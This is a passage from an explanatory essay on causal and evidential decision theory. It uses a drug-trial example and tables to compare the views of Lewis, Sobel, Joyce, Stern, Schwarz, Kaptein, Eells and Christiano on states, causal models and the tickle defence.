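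Blood pressure itself is a suitable state only if the drug does not affect it, so someone who does not know whether the drug affects blood pressure or the reverse does not know whether they can use it. Stern objects more generally to simply telling agents to use states that their acts cannot affect, since an agent can reasonably be unsure whether its act affects a state. Lewis's rule avoids this problem by including that uncertainty in the agent's credences.

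### The same choice described with different states

The table shows what the patient would get from each list of states, using the 1,000 records and the assumption that blood pressure influences who takes the drug. For the states "recovers" and "does not recover", the credence in recovery is 0.64, the overall rate in the records.

| States | Value of taking the drug | Value of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
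| Recovers, does not recover | 59 | 64 |
| A single state | 53 | 70 |
| High or normal blood pressure | 65 | 55 |
| Four response types | 65 | 55 |

A formula is partition invariant if every way of dividing the possibilities into states gives the same expected utility. Lewis recognised that the state-based formula lacks this property, and gave an extreme case in which each state specifies how good everything turns out to be. Within such a state no act is better than any other, so the formula gives every act the same expected utility.

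The choice of states matters in Newcomb's problem too. With the states "the million is there" and "the box is empty", the agent should take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes the problem with the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". If the agent has a credence of 0.95 that the prediction is right, the state-based formula gives the same values as the evidential rule and favours taking one box. These states accurately describe the possibilities, but the agent's act affects which one holds. If the million is there, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

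Lewis dealt with this by allowing only dependency hypotheses as states. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel looked for a formula that would work with any states. He started from complete possible worlds, each of which includes the agent's act:

U(A) = Σ P(A > W) · u(W), summed over worlds W,

where A > W means that W would be the actual world if the agent did A. He then proved that this equals

U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A given S)

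for any list of states. Here u(A given S) is the average utility of what A would lead to, supposing that S is in fact true. It can differ from the utility of A and S occurring together.

With this formula the patient can use "recovers" and "does not recover" after all. Suppose the drug never prevents recovery, and the patient thinks themselves equally likely to take it or refuse it whatever their response type. Their credence that they will recover is then 0.625. If they are going to recover, there is still a 12 per cent chance that this is only because they are going to take the drug. Given recovery, refusing is therefore worth 88 and not 100. If they are not going to recover, there is a 20 per cent chance that the drug would have cured them, so taking it is worth 0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 5 = 15 and not −5. The expected utilities are

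0.625 × 95 + 0.375 × 15 = 65 for taking the drug, and

0.625 × 88 + 0.375 × 0 = 55 for refusing it.

This corrects the dominance error, but the patient needed the response types to find the 12 and 20 per cent figures. Sobel's conditional, "A > B", is also defined in causal terms. Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that it is true in two cases: B is already true and would stay true if the agent did A, or B is false but would become true as a causal consequence of A. An agent using Sobel's formula can choose any states it likes, but it still needs to judge what its act would cause.

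Joyce changes the probabilities as well as the utilities. He replaces the agent's credences with credences "imaged" on the act, which express what the agent thinks would be the case if it performed the act. To find them, the agent takes each world in which it does something else and moves that world's probability to the nearest worlds in which it performs the act. Causal relations determine which worlds count as near. Writing Pᴬ for the imaged credences, Joyce's formula is in simple cases

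U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) · [Σ Pᴬ(W | S) · u(W)].

Imaging and conditioning treat the worlds where the patient refuses the drug differently. Suppose the patient thinks they are typical of the people in the records and has a credence of 0.5 that they will take the drug. With the drug, the recovery probabilities are again 0.58 for people who were going to take it and 0.82 for those who were not. Conditioning on taking the drug discards the second group and gives 0.58. Imaging keeps both groups and gives 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.70. With "recovers" and "does not recover" as the states, Joyce's formula then gives 0.70 × 95 − 0.30 × 5 = 65.

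In this example, the imaged probability of recovery, 0.82, equals P(Y | do(take)). The patient calculated it without a do-operator, but it still depends on a causal assumption.

*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) uses imaging in an argument that causal and evidential theorists share most of their theory. Both evaluate an act on the supposition that the agent performs it, but evidential theorists suppose by conditioning and causal theorists by imaging. Joyce believes that any reasonable decision rule must use the agent's beliefs about what its acts would cause, and that these beliefs do not reduce to conditional probabilities of claims without causal content. He says that he gives no argument for this.

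### Small worlds

Joyce thinks partition invariance is essential because people make "small world" decisions, in which the state and the act leave unsettled much of what the agent cares about. He argues that Savage's formula is certain to be correct only in a "grand world" decision, where the state and the act together settle all of it. He makes the same objection to causal decision theory as Lewis and Sobel usually state it, since a formula that needs a special list of states applies only to problems posed in the right way.

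The number of dependency hypotheses grows quickly with the number of things the agent cares about. Suppose the patient cares about ten separate yes-or-no matters, such as recovering, sleeping well and being able to drive. Each act then has 1,024 possible outcomes, and the two acts together have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes. As Stern puts the objection, people cannot even entertain hypotheses as detailed as Lewis's, let alone assign credences to them.

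Savage knew that his theory could not be applied on that scale. Taken literally, it requires a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency, which he called "utterly ridiculous". He thought people could not plan even a picnic this way. They have to consider only a small world, which ignores some distinctions between the states of a larger one. He could not give exact rules for choosing a small world and doubted that there were any, though he thought people had plenty of practice at it and mostly agreed on the choice.

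When the description of an outcome leaves out a distinction that matters to the agent, its utility can depend on a causal question that is easy to miss. Suppose the records show that half of the people who took the drug and recovered were tired afterwards, and that the patient would count this tiredness as a loss of 20. Reducing the value of recovering with the drug from 95 to 85 is correct only if the patient would have a one-half chance of being tired if they took the drug and recovered. The records don't settle that, because the tired half may be mostly people whose high blood pressure would have made them tired anyway. Joyce's formula covers such cases because it uses imaged credences to find the utility of a coarse outcome as well as its probability.

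The objection is weaker against Lewis's rule than one would expect from the number of hypotheses. The drug patient did not have to settle how many people recover only if treated, because the value of each act depended only on the combined credence in two of the states. Lewis let a simple conditional stand for all the detailed hypotheses that agree with it. "If I took the drug, I would recover" covers two of the four response types, and a patient with a credence of 0.70 in it need not distinguish them.

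The patient does have to understand the conditional in the right way. Someone might reason that if they took the drug, it would be because they had high blood pressure, and so they would probably not do well. Lewis excludes this reasoning, which works back from the act to its causes and then forward again. Stern considers the proposal open to dispute, partly because many philosophers find Lewis's reading of the conditional implausible. His own solution, in *Interventionist decision theory* (Stern 2017), keeps Lewis's formula but uses causal models as the hypotheses.

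## Combining several causal models, and what they add to states

An agent that uses causal models as hypotheses may not know which of them is true, so it needs a way to combine them. If it calculates a single credence in each outcome given each act from everything it believes about the models, an act and an outcome can look connected even when they are independent in every model it takes seriously.

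### Correlations that come from doubt

Schwarz shows this in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, with an example based on Fisher's suggestion about smoking. Suppose someone is certain that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that they can intervene on whether they smoke. They are unsure only about the chances, and have credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that they will intervene to smoke and the chance that they will get cancer are both 0.9. On the second, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on each hypothesis, as the causal Markov condition requires.

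The table shows how this would work out for 200 people, 100 for each hypothesis.

| | Intervene to smoke | Of these, get cancer | Do not smoke | Of these, get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Second hypothesis | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 100 | 18 |

The person's credence in getting cancer is therefore 0.82 given that they intervene to smoke and 0.18 given that they do not. Intervening to smoke is evidence for the first hypothesis, raising their credence in it from 0.5 to 0.9, and cancer is likely if that hypothesis is true.

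Suppose smoking is worth 5 to them and cancer −100. If they follow Glymour and Meek and condition on the intervention, smoking has an expected value of 5 − 82 = −77, and not smoking has an expected value of −18. They would therefore give up smoking, which they enjoy, to avoid a cancer they are certain it does not cause. Neither of the earlier difficulties explains this result, because they have had no news from an oracle and are sure they are intervening.

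Stern gives an example in which similar credences are plainly reasonable. Two meteorologists disagree about the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. One puts both chances at 0.8 and the other puts both at 0.4, and both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a credence of 0.6 in bad air. If it then rains in New Orleans, their credence in the first meteorologist should rise to two thirds, and their credence in bad air to about 0.67. The rain doesn't affect the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which meteorologist to believe. Stern concludes that the Markov condition applies to the chances within each model and not to the credences of someone unsure which model is true.

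Stern also considers a way to avoid this conclusion, from work by Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu. The person could keep the two sets of chances separate instead of blending them into one credence, so that the events remain independent in each set. Stern accepts that this may be reasonable for someone with no opinion about which forecaster is right. But someone who does have an opinion should use it. For example, a person who thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed should have a credence of 0.75 in heads.

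If Stern is right, the smoker's credences are reasonable and the mistake lies in using them this way to choose an act.

### Averaging the value of each act

Stern's remedy, which he published in 2017, is to evaluate each act separately within each causal model and then average the results:

U(a) = Σ P(K) · V(do(a), K), summed over causal models K.

Here V(do(a), K) is the expected utility of intervening to do a if K is the true model. The weights P(K) are the agent's credences before it acts, so they are the same for every act. In the smoking example, the probability of cancer is 0.9 for both acts on the first hypothesis and 0.1 for both on the second, so it averages 0.5 for each act. Smoking then has an expected utility of −45 and not smoking −50, so the person should smoke.

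Stern's later condition that every option must have the same chance would also remove the false connection, but his 2017 rule works without it. In *The Chances of Choices*, he says that the rule still gives the causal recommendations when the agent has no exotic evidence. However, the agent no longer always picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it, which evidential theorists regard as the entire purpose of a decision rule.

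For Stern, a causal model is a graph together with a set of chances that satisfies the Markov condition. An agent that takes two graphs seriously, with two possible sets of chances for each, therefore has four models to average over. The smoker, who was unsure about the chances, can use the same rule as the drug patient, who is unsure about an arrow.

Let p be the patient's credence that blood pressure is a confounder, and suppose the rest of their credence goes to the graph in which the drug raises blood pressure. Taking the drug is worth 65p + 53(1 − p), and refusing it is worth 55p + 70(1 − p). Compared with refusing, taking the drug gains 10 units if blood pressure is a confounder and loses 17 if the drug raises it, so the patient should take the drug only if p is above 17/27, or about 0.63.

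This threshold is the same as for the earlier patient, who knew the graph but doubted that their choice was an intervention, because the raw recovery rates give the values 53 and 70 in both cases. The raw rates mattered for that patient because the choice might be a sign of high blood pressure, whereas here they matter because the drug might cause high blood pressure.

The patient might also consider the graph in which worry and diet both raise blood pressure. The raw rates are correct there too, so taking the drug also loses 17 units. The patient can assign a combined credence to the two graphs that count against the drug, without deciding how likely each one is.

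A patient who starts with p at 0.5 should refuse the drug, since refusing is worth 62.5 and taking it is worth 59. More records of the same kind would not change that decision. To switch to taking it, the patient would need evidence that is at least 1.7 times as probable if blood pressure is a confounder as it is if the drug raises blood pressure.

Records from people who live near a pharmacy could help the patient decide between the two graphs. Half of these people should have high blood pressure if blood pressure influences who takes the drug (the first graph), compared with 56 per cent if the drug raises blood pressure (the second). Suppose the patient finds records of 100 such people and exactly 50 have high blood pressure. That result is about 2.1 times as probable on the first graph as on the second, so p rises to about 0.67 and the patient should take the drug. This assumes that living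 near a pharmacy is connected with blood pressure only through the drug.

By averaging, the patient can also work out how much it is worth to settle the question. With p at 0.5, the best they can expect is 62.5. If they could learn which graph was right before choosing, they would expect 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 70 = 67.5, so the answer is worth up to 5 units to them. A patient who treated one graph as certain would see no value in finding out.

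### Picking the likeliest model instead

Researchers often settle on one graph. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) compares this with averaging over several graphs. For example, a government agency might find that people who attended a job training programme are more likely to be employed. The training may have helped them, or people with better prospects may have been keener to attend. If the agency gives the first explanation a probability of 0.6, it would usually expand the programme as though the training certainly worked.

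Kaptein finds that averaging helps most if the agent is seriously unsure about the graph, the graphs call for very different acts, and the wrong act is much worse than the right one. For the drug patient, averaging and adopting the likelier graph lead to different choices only if p is between 0.5 and 0.63. At p = 0.6, a patient who adopted the likelier graph would take the drug, although taking it is worth 60.2 and refusing it 61. The largest expected loss from adopting the likelier graph is 3.5 units, when p is barely above 0.5.

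A proof in the same paper shows that averaging gives the lowest expected loss, but this follows almost directly from how Kaptein defines averaging. The proof also assumes that the true graph is one of the candidates and that the agent's initial credences match the process that produced the data.

The simulations are more informative. Kaptein generated data for two continuous variables, one of which caused the other, and had a program estimate the direction of causation before choosing how strongly to act. Over 6,400 runs, averaging over the graphs reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with picking the more likely one. The benefit was greatest in small samples, where the program was less sure of the direction. It roughly halved when strong action carried a larger penalty, because both methods then led to weaker action.

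The result also depended on how the program estimated the causal direction. Averaging reduced the loss by 0.144 when the program looked for a direction in which the supposed effect was a function of its cause plus noise unrelated to the cause. It reduced the loss by 0.062 when the program used a simpler method based on regression.

The conditions were favourable because Kaptein deliberately generated data with curved relationships or uneven noise, which such methods can use to find the causal direction. The program's probability for each graph was the share of 100 resampled data sets that favoured it, which is only a rough stand-in for a credence. The simulations also left out yes-or-no treatments such as the drug, because Kaptein knows of no good method for estimating each graph's probability in such cases.

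Kaptein warns that averaging can fail when only a large action avoids a heavy loss. If the best actions on two graphs are large but in opposite directions, their average is close to zero and does badly on both. This problem comes from averaging the actions themselves. An agent that instead averaged the value of each action across the graphs, as Stern's rule requires, would reject an action near zero because it does badly on both. The difference did not matter in the simulations, because the losses grew with the square of the error and so the average action also had the lowest average loss. The drug patient has to average values in any case, since their options cannot be averaged.

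### A theorem for an unknown graph

Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with some set of credences and utilities. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, adapt this result to an agent that does not know the causal model. They state that its preferences are rational in Savage's sense if and only if there are a utility function u and a probability distribution over causal models g such that it ranks acts by

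Σ u(c) · [Σ P_g(c | do(a)) · P(g)],

where the inner sum runs over the models and the outer one over the consequences c. If the consequences include everything the agent cares about, such as the drug's cost of 5 units, this gives the same values as Stern's rule. The credence P(g) does not change with the act, so the formula avoids the false connection in the smoking example.

To reach this result, Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues add to Savage's conditions the axiom that choosing an act is the same as intervening on a variable in the true causal model. Their proof also assumes that the agent's uncertainty about consequences divides into uncertainty about which model is true and uncertainty about what happens within each model. As they note, Savage's original theorem has no causal interpretation. The causal content comes from the added assumptions, so their theorem doesn't show that an agent with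 consistent preferences must have credences about causal graphs.

The theorem also does not explain where those credences come from, and a single choice reveals little about them. If the patient is deciding between the two main graphs and takes the drug, one can infer only that p is at least 17/27.

*Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) applies the same formula to several agents whose acts affect one another. Each agent has its own credences about the model, and the agents are in equilibrium if none expects to do better by changing only its own act.

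### Models in place of states

Stern's rule uses causal models where Savage's uses states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 book by Paul Weirich for the similar view that a graph and its probabilities together express a dependency hypothesis, because they imply what each act would bring about.

Causal models improve on Lewis's own dependency hypotheses because they can be small. Joyce objected that people cannot use a rule whose hypotheses cover everything they care about. Stern replies that a causal model can leave out most of the world, as long as it includes every common cause of two or more of its variables. The drug graph leaves out the drug's chemistry, so it stands for all the different, more detailed graphs that are compatible with it.

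The condition about common causes is still demanding, because the patient has to think of everything that might influence both drug-taking and recovery. Stern says that an ideally rational agent would include any variable it thought might be a common cause, then divide its credence between models in which that variable is a common cause and models in which it is not. He allows that people may sometimes have to fall short of this. He also suspects that the condition could be weaker, since a model can omit a remote common cause if it includes a nearer one that carries all the remote one's influence. For example, if salty food affected drug-taking and recovery only by raising blood pressure, the patient could leave it out of a model that included blood pressure.

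Stern also thinks that causal models give the right answer for a better reason. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that Lewis's use of conditionals such as "If I took the drug, I would recover" makes the answer depend on a theory of what such conditionals mean. Someone who would smoke in Fisher's case does so because smoking cannot change their genes, which they can see without a theory of conditionals. Causal models let them reason directly from that fact.

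Stern points out that an agent following Pearl's version of the rule has to build the same models as one following Stern's. Pearl's version therefore saves the agent no work, although it may seem to avoid the problem of finding suitable states because it has no states and lets the probability of an outcome vary with the act. Unlike Pearl's formula, Stern's includes the models explicitly, with a credence attached to each.

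On Stern's interpretation, a patient who is still deciding can accept the drug graph's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for taking the drug without predicting what they will do after thinking it over. Stern reads such probabilities as the chances of acting in a certain way without making a decision. For example, a habitual smoker can sensibly ask how likely they are to smoke at the bar tonight if they never stop to think about it. Likewise, if the patient is typical of the people in the records, 0.8 and 0.2 are the chances that they would take the drug if they didn't deliberate.

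### Whether the agent still needs interventions

Schwarz notes that Stern's rule excludes misleading correlations both by using the same weights for every act and by treating the act as an intervention within each model. He argues that the first suffices if the agent makes its models fine enough.

In the drug example, the patient could split the graph in which blood pressure is a confounder into two models, one where their blood pressure is certainly high and one where it is certainly normal. Taking the drug is no longer a sign of high blood pressure within either model, so ordinary conditional probabilities give the right answer. They also give the right answer if the drug raises blood pressure, because nothing then confounds the drug and recovery. The table gives the patient's credences and the values of the two acts.

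| Model | Credence | Taking the drug | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure influences who takes the drug, and the patient's is high | p/2 | 45 | 30 |
| Blood pressure influences who takes the drug, and the patient's is normal | p/2 | 85 | 80 |
| The drug raises blood pressure | 1 − p | 53 | 70 |

The averages are again 65p + 53(1 − p) and 55p + 70(1 − p), and the patient has not used the do-operator. The same method works for Newcomb's problem, with one model in which the million is certainly in the box and another in which the box is certainly empty. Schwarz saw this as a way around his own objections to interventions. He added that the result is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with the hypotheses written as causal models.

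Schwarz later changed his mind about part of this. In *IDT again*, he reports that Stern persuaded him in conversation that the finer models violate the minimality condition, which most users of causal graphs accept. It requires that a graph contain no arrow that could be removed without violating the Markov condition. In the model where the million is certainly in the box, the contents are the same whatever the predictor expected, so the agent must remove the arrow from the prediction to the contents. But a graph without that arrow misdescribes the problem, since the predictor did decide what to put in the box.

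Schwarz considers keeping the arrow, so that the contents depend on the prediction even though their probability is 1. But if the act is evidence about the prediction, and the prediction makes a difference to the contents, then taking one box again makes the million more likely. To prevent this, the agent would need unusual conditional probabilities, on which a prediction of one-boxing makes one-boxing likely but one-boxing does not make the prediction likely. Schwarz thinks such a view is not wholly unreasonable. However, the agent can then do without interventions only because the conditional probabilities already include causal relations.

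Schwarz thinks an agent that sticks to orthodox causal models probably has to represent Newcomb's problem with a single model, at least if it knows how often the predictor is right. Stern's rule then favours taking both boxes only if the choice is an intervention, but the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever it decides. Schwarz concludes that even Stern's rule can lead an agent to act on a mere correlation, and he is now more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory.

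This retreat does not affect the first part of Stern's remedy. The smoker in the first example is certain of intervening, and averaging with fixed weights removes the false connection without finer models.

The finer hypotheses also still work as states, because the minimality condition limits what can count as a causal model, and the states in Skyrms's or Lewis's theory don't have to be causal models.

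The patient could even satisfy the condition by leaving blood pressure out of the graph and using two models, one for people with high blood pressure and one for people with normal blood pressure. Each would have a single arrow, from the drug to recovery, and neither would contain an idle arrow. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem could use two models, each with a single arrow from the act to the winnings. This is a possible answer to Schwarz, though it requires the agent to judge beforehand that the act has no effect on whatever the models leave out.

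That judgement requires causal knowledge. As with states, splitting by blood pressure gives the wrong values if the drug raises blood pressure, or if worry and diet do. Schwarz's original argument therefore shows that an agent can sometimes replace interventions with finer hypotheses, but the agent must know enough about the causal structure to choose the right hypotheses.

### What a graph costs and what the agent gets for it

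An agent that can reach the same values with states needs some other reason to draw a graph. One common reason is that a graph can greatly reduce the number of probabilities the agent has to supply.

Suppose a decision involves ten yes-or-no variables. These have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and a full table needs 1,023 probabilities, since the last follows from the others. In a graph where each variable has at most two direct causes, the agent needs at most four probabilities per variable, one for each combination of its causes. That makes at most 40. (The exact maximum is 35, because in a graph without loops at least one variable has no causes and another has at most one.)

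The reduction comes from the arrows the graph leaves out. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and a graph of this kind has at most 17 arrows, so the agent has to believe that in at least 28 pairs neither variable has a direct effect on the other. If some of these beliefs are wrong, the smaller set of probabilities may give a wrong answer.

The drug graph has no missing arrows, so it needs as many probabilities as a full table for three yes-or-no variables, which is seven. The graph uses one for blood pressure, two for drug-taking and four for recovery. The patient can ignore the two for drug-taking when choosing, but they would need the same remaining five if they used high and normal blood pressure as states instead.

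What the patient does get from the graph is an answer to questions that they did not have in mind when they drew it. Suppose a doctor offers to lower their blood pressure directly. On the graph in which blood pressure is a confounder, the patient sets B to normal and leaves everything else alone. People with normal blood pressure take the drug with probability 0.2, so the probability of recovery is

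P(Y | do(B = normal)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82,

compared with 0.64 if nobody intervenes. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 0.82 in the smoking example.) If the patient also takes the drug, the probability is 0.9.

The table of response types cannot give this figure, because its states specify only how the patient would respond to the drug. With the new treatment, the patient can have either treatment, both or neither. These four possible acts give 16 response types, and the patient would need new credences for them. High and normal blood pressure would no longer work as states either, because the new treatment affects blood pressure.

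The patient can also ask this new question on the other graphs. If the drug raises blood pressure, half the patients take it whatever their blood pressure, so lowering everyone's blood pressure would lead to recovery with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. A patient unsure which of these two graphs is right can't easily decide about the drug, but lowering their blood pressure is the better choice on both. On the graph with worry and diet, however, blood pressure has no effect on recovery, so lowering it would leave the probability at 0.64.

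The figure of 0.82 therefore depends on assumptions the patient did not need for the original choice. To decide about the drug, they only had to know that recovery rates within each blood-pressure group reflected the drug's effect. To decide about the new treatment, they also have to believe that blood pressure itself affects recovery, and that someone whose blood pressure is lowered by treatment will do as well as someone who never had high blood pressure. If the treatment has side effects or high blood pressure has already done lasting damage, the true figure will be lower.

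Using a graph also requires general assumptions. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues take as axioms that the model includes all relevant causes and that intervening on one variable does not change how the others work. Johnston and colleagues start from a bare model without such assumptions. The table compares what the drug patient would have to supply under each approach.

| What the patient uses | Probabilities needed | Causal judgement needed | What else the patient could work out |
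|---|---|---|---|
| A recovery rate for each act | 2 | That each rate is what would follow from the act | Nothing further |
| Four response types | 3 | That the act does not change the credence in each type | How often the drug prevents recovery |
| High and normal blood pressure as states | 5 | That the drug does not affect blood pressure and there is no other confounder | Recovery rates in a town where high blood pressure is rarer |
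| One causal graph | 5, or 7 with the usual rates of drug-taking | The direction of every arrow, and that no common cause is missing | The effect of lowering blood pressure |
| The two main graphs | 7, plus a credence in one of the graphs | That one of the two is right | How much it is worth to find out which |

The last approach is manageable for the patient because there are only 25 possible graphs for three variables. The records rule out all but the six that join every pair of variables, and only two of those put recovery last. For ten variables there are more than four billion billion graphs. Kaptein says that averaging over all of them quickly becomes impractical as variables are added, and that there is still no general way to calculate each graph's probability. The agent could use expert knowledge to exclude most graphs, or average only over the few that fit the data best, but either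 shortcut may leave out the true graph.

How much of this work is worthwhile depends on how many choices the agent expects to make. If there are ten yes-or-no variables, and each can be set to yes, set to no or left alone, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A graph with 35 probabilities gives a prediction for every combination, which could be very useful to a hospital that may try many treatments. A patient making a single decision about one drug, with a good trial of people like themselves, needs only the recovery rates with and without the drug.

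## Deciding from conditional probabilities alone

Splitting the possibilities into finer hypotheses removed the do-operator but not the causal judgement. Defenders of the evidential rule hope to remove both. One motive, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, while many philosophers consider causal influence ill-defined. An evidential agent needs only P(y | a). A patient who applies the evidential rule to the hospital's figures alone refuses the drug. But an evidential agent should condition on everything it knows, and the patient knows things about themselves that are not in the table.

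### Knowing the reasons for one's own act

Suppose the correlation in the records arose because doctors measured people's blood pressure and recommended the drug mostly to those with high readings, and people followed their advice. Taking the drug was then a sign of high blood pressure only because it was a sign of a recommendation. The patient now deciding has had neither a measurement nor a recommendation, so their choice is no evidence about their blood pressure. Their credence in having high blood pressure is 0.5 whichever option they consider, and the evidential rule gives 65 for taking the drug and 55 for refusing it.

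In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells built a general defence of evidential decision theory on this idea. Its name, the tickle defence, comes from an imaginary agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in one finger whenever the million is in the box. After feeling the tickle, the agent learns nothing more about the box from its own choice. Eells thought that real agents always have something just as good, namely knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Let T describe those beliefs and desires, and let C be a common cause of the act A and the state S. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps:

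1. The common cause affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).
2. The agent is certain of T, so T drops out and P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence holds in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act was evidence about the state only by being evidence about C, so P(S | A, T) = P(S | T).

Each state then has the same probability whatever the agent does, and the evidential rule recommends taking both boxes.

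The argument also works if the patient's reasons are signs of illness. Suppose headaches explain the whole correlation between blood pressure and drug-taking. Of the people with high blood pressure, 87.5 per cent have headaches, compared with 12.5 per cent of the others. People with headaches take the drug with probability 0.9, and people without them take it with probability 0.1. Headaches make no difference to recovery once blood pressure is known.

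| | Share of those who took the drug | Share of those who refused | Value of taking it | Value of refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches | 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 | 36.25 |
| No headaches | 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 80 | 73.75 |

The raw figures of 53 and 70 mix the two rows in different proportions. A patient who knows whether they have headaches can compare the two options within one row, and taking the drug is better in both rows.

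This patient doesn't have to work out which variables to adjust for. Every back-door path begins with a direct cause of the act, so an agent that knows all the direct causes of its act has blocked every such path without drawing any of them.

### Motives the agent does not know

Eells's argument starts with a causal claim about the agent. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes a passage in which Eells assumes that the claim is true and that the agent believes it. The drug patient must therefore believe that high blood pressure could influence their choice only through reasons they are aware of. High blood pressure might instead make them slightly restless without their noticing, and restless people might be more willing to take a pill. Eells also had to rule out that the common cause changes the agent's decision rule. According to Khan, he thought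 agents would expect their training and genetic make-up to outweigh any such influence.

The drug patient can tolerate some ignorance of their motives. If choosing the drug would raise their credence in high blood pressure from 0.5 to 0.6, and refusing would lower it to 0.4, taking the drug is worth 61 and refusing it 60. The recommendation changes only when the shift in each direction exceeds one ninth. An agent facing Newcomb's problem can tolerate far less ignorance, because taking both boxes is better only if the choice changes the probability of the million by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The agent would need nearly perfect self-knowledge to be sure the change is that small.

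*Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes Eells's condition that decision makers monitor their deliberation and know what they believe and want. Huttegger thinks this doesn't specify how they come to know this or whether the relevant beliefs are those at the start or the end of deliberation. Richard Jeffrey chose the beliefs at the end. In Huttegger's own account, the agent gradually updates its beliefs on the evidence that its likely act provides, so the correlation between act and state fades as it deliberates. Causal and evidential decision theory then disagree only when the agent expects not to be fully effective, for instance if it doubts that it will do what it decides.

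Khan finds a further limit in the Death in Damascus problem. Death has predicted whether someone will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. Surviving is worth 10, and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. The evidential rule recommends staying, since Death will probably be in the chosen city either way and staying avoids that reduction. Under the causal rule, each city looks worse once the person leans towards it, and some causal theorists recommend fleeing with a probability slightly below one half. Khan proves that Huttegger's process always leads to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but that its result here depends on exactly how the correlation fades.

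### An argument about an HIV treatment

The patient can tell from self-knowledge how their choice relates to their health, but they still have to use other people's records to learn what the drug does. In an online exchange, critics and defenders of the evidential rule argued about this using the example of HAART, a combination of HIV drugs. Doctors gave HAART mainly to sicker patients, so the people who received it died more often.

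One critic described a study with two rounds of treatment. In the first round, patients are randomly assigned to get HAART or not. Doctors then record everyone's vital signs and use them to decide who gets it in the second round. A new patient arrives whose vital signs nobody has measured. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 earlier patients.

| First round | Vital signs afterwards | Deaths if treated in second round | Deaths if not treated in second round |
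|---|---|---|---|
| HAART | Poor | 90 of 180 | 14 of 20 |
| HAART | Good | 3 of 30 | 54 of 270 |
| No HAART | Poor | 135 of 270 | 21 of 30 |
| No HAART | Good | 2 of 20 | 36 of 180 |

Of the 210 patients who got HAART both times, 93 (44 per cent) died. Of the 210 who never got it, 57 (27 per cent) died. The critic's solution weights the death rate for each set of vital signs by how common those signs are after getting or not getting HAART the first time. If everyone got HAART twice, the death rate would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. If nobody got it, the rate would be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. Weighting by the vital signs of all 1,000 patients gives 30 and 45 per cent, which leaves out the benefit of the first round. To get the right answer, one has to know that the vital signs are an effect of the first treatment and a cause of the second.

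The main defender replied that an evidential agent would not use the raw death rates as its probabilities. "This patient dies after I treat them" is a different event from "someone in the records died after treatment". The agent also knows that doctors chose sicker patients to treat, and that a treatment usually has similar effects in similar bodies. A good prior contains such knowledge, or includes enough causal hypotheses for the agent to learn from the data. The agent can also give each causal graph a credence, work out what the graph implies for its own case and average the results. For the drug patient, this gives the same values as Stern's rule, provided the patient's choice is no evidence about their blood pressure or about which graph is right.

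The critic replied that filling in this prior is itself causal modelling. "Confounder" is a causal term, and textbook statements of evidential decision theory do not mention confounders. If "I treat the patient" obeys the axioms of do(treat), the defender has only changed the notation, and if it doesn't, the answers will be wrong.

The defender was right that an agent can use causal analysis to form its beliefs without adopting the causal rule. It could work out the effect of HAART from such an analysis and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it would treat its choice as evidence about the prediction. But this doesn't help an agent that hoped to avoid causal judgement, because the defender's method for the HIV records begins with assumptions about how doctors assigned the treatment and how it works in the body.

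### Causal graphs as summaries of belief

Paul Christiano thinks that an evidential agent can use causal graphs without a separate notion of cause. In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist?*, he treats a graph as a summary of statistical relationships and holds that nothing else about causality matters to a decision. He argues that the evidential and causal rules agree if the agent's credences satisfy every independence in the graph and the agent conditions on "I choose a after receiving inputs z" instead of just "I choose a". Once the agent has taken its inputs into account, its act gives no further evidence about what caused them, so any remaining correlation between act and outcome is due to the act's effects.

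Christiano's graph has to include the agent and all the computation behind its decision, which makes it far too large to reason about. But the agent can drop everything upstream of the act, since none of it affects the recommendation. Some commenters object that causal decision theory keeps the agent out of the graph, and that Christiano has merged two theories by redefining them. Others reply that a causal agent can believe its acts have causes and ignore them when choosing. The drug graph supports this reply, because it includes causes of drug-taking that the interventional rule cuts off.

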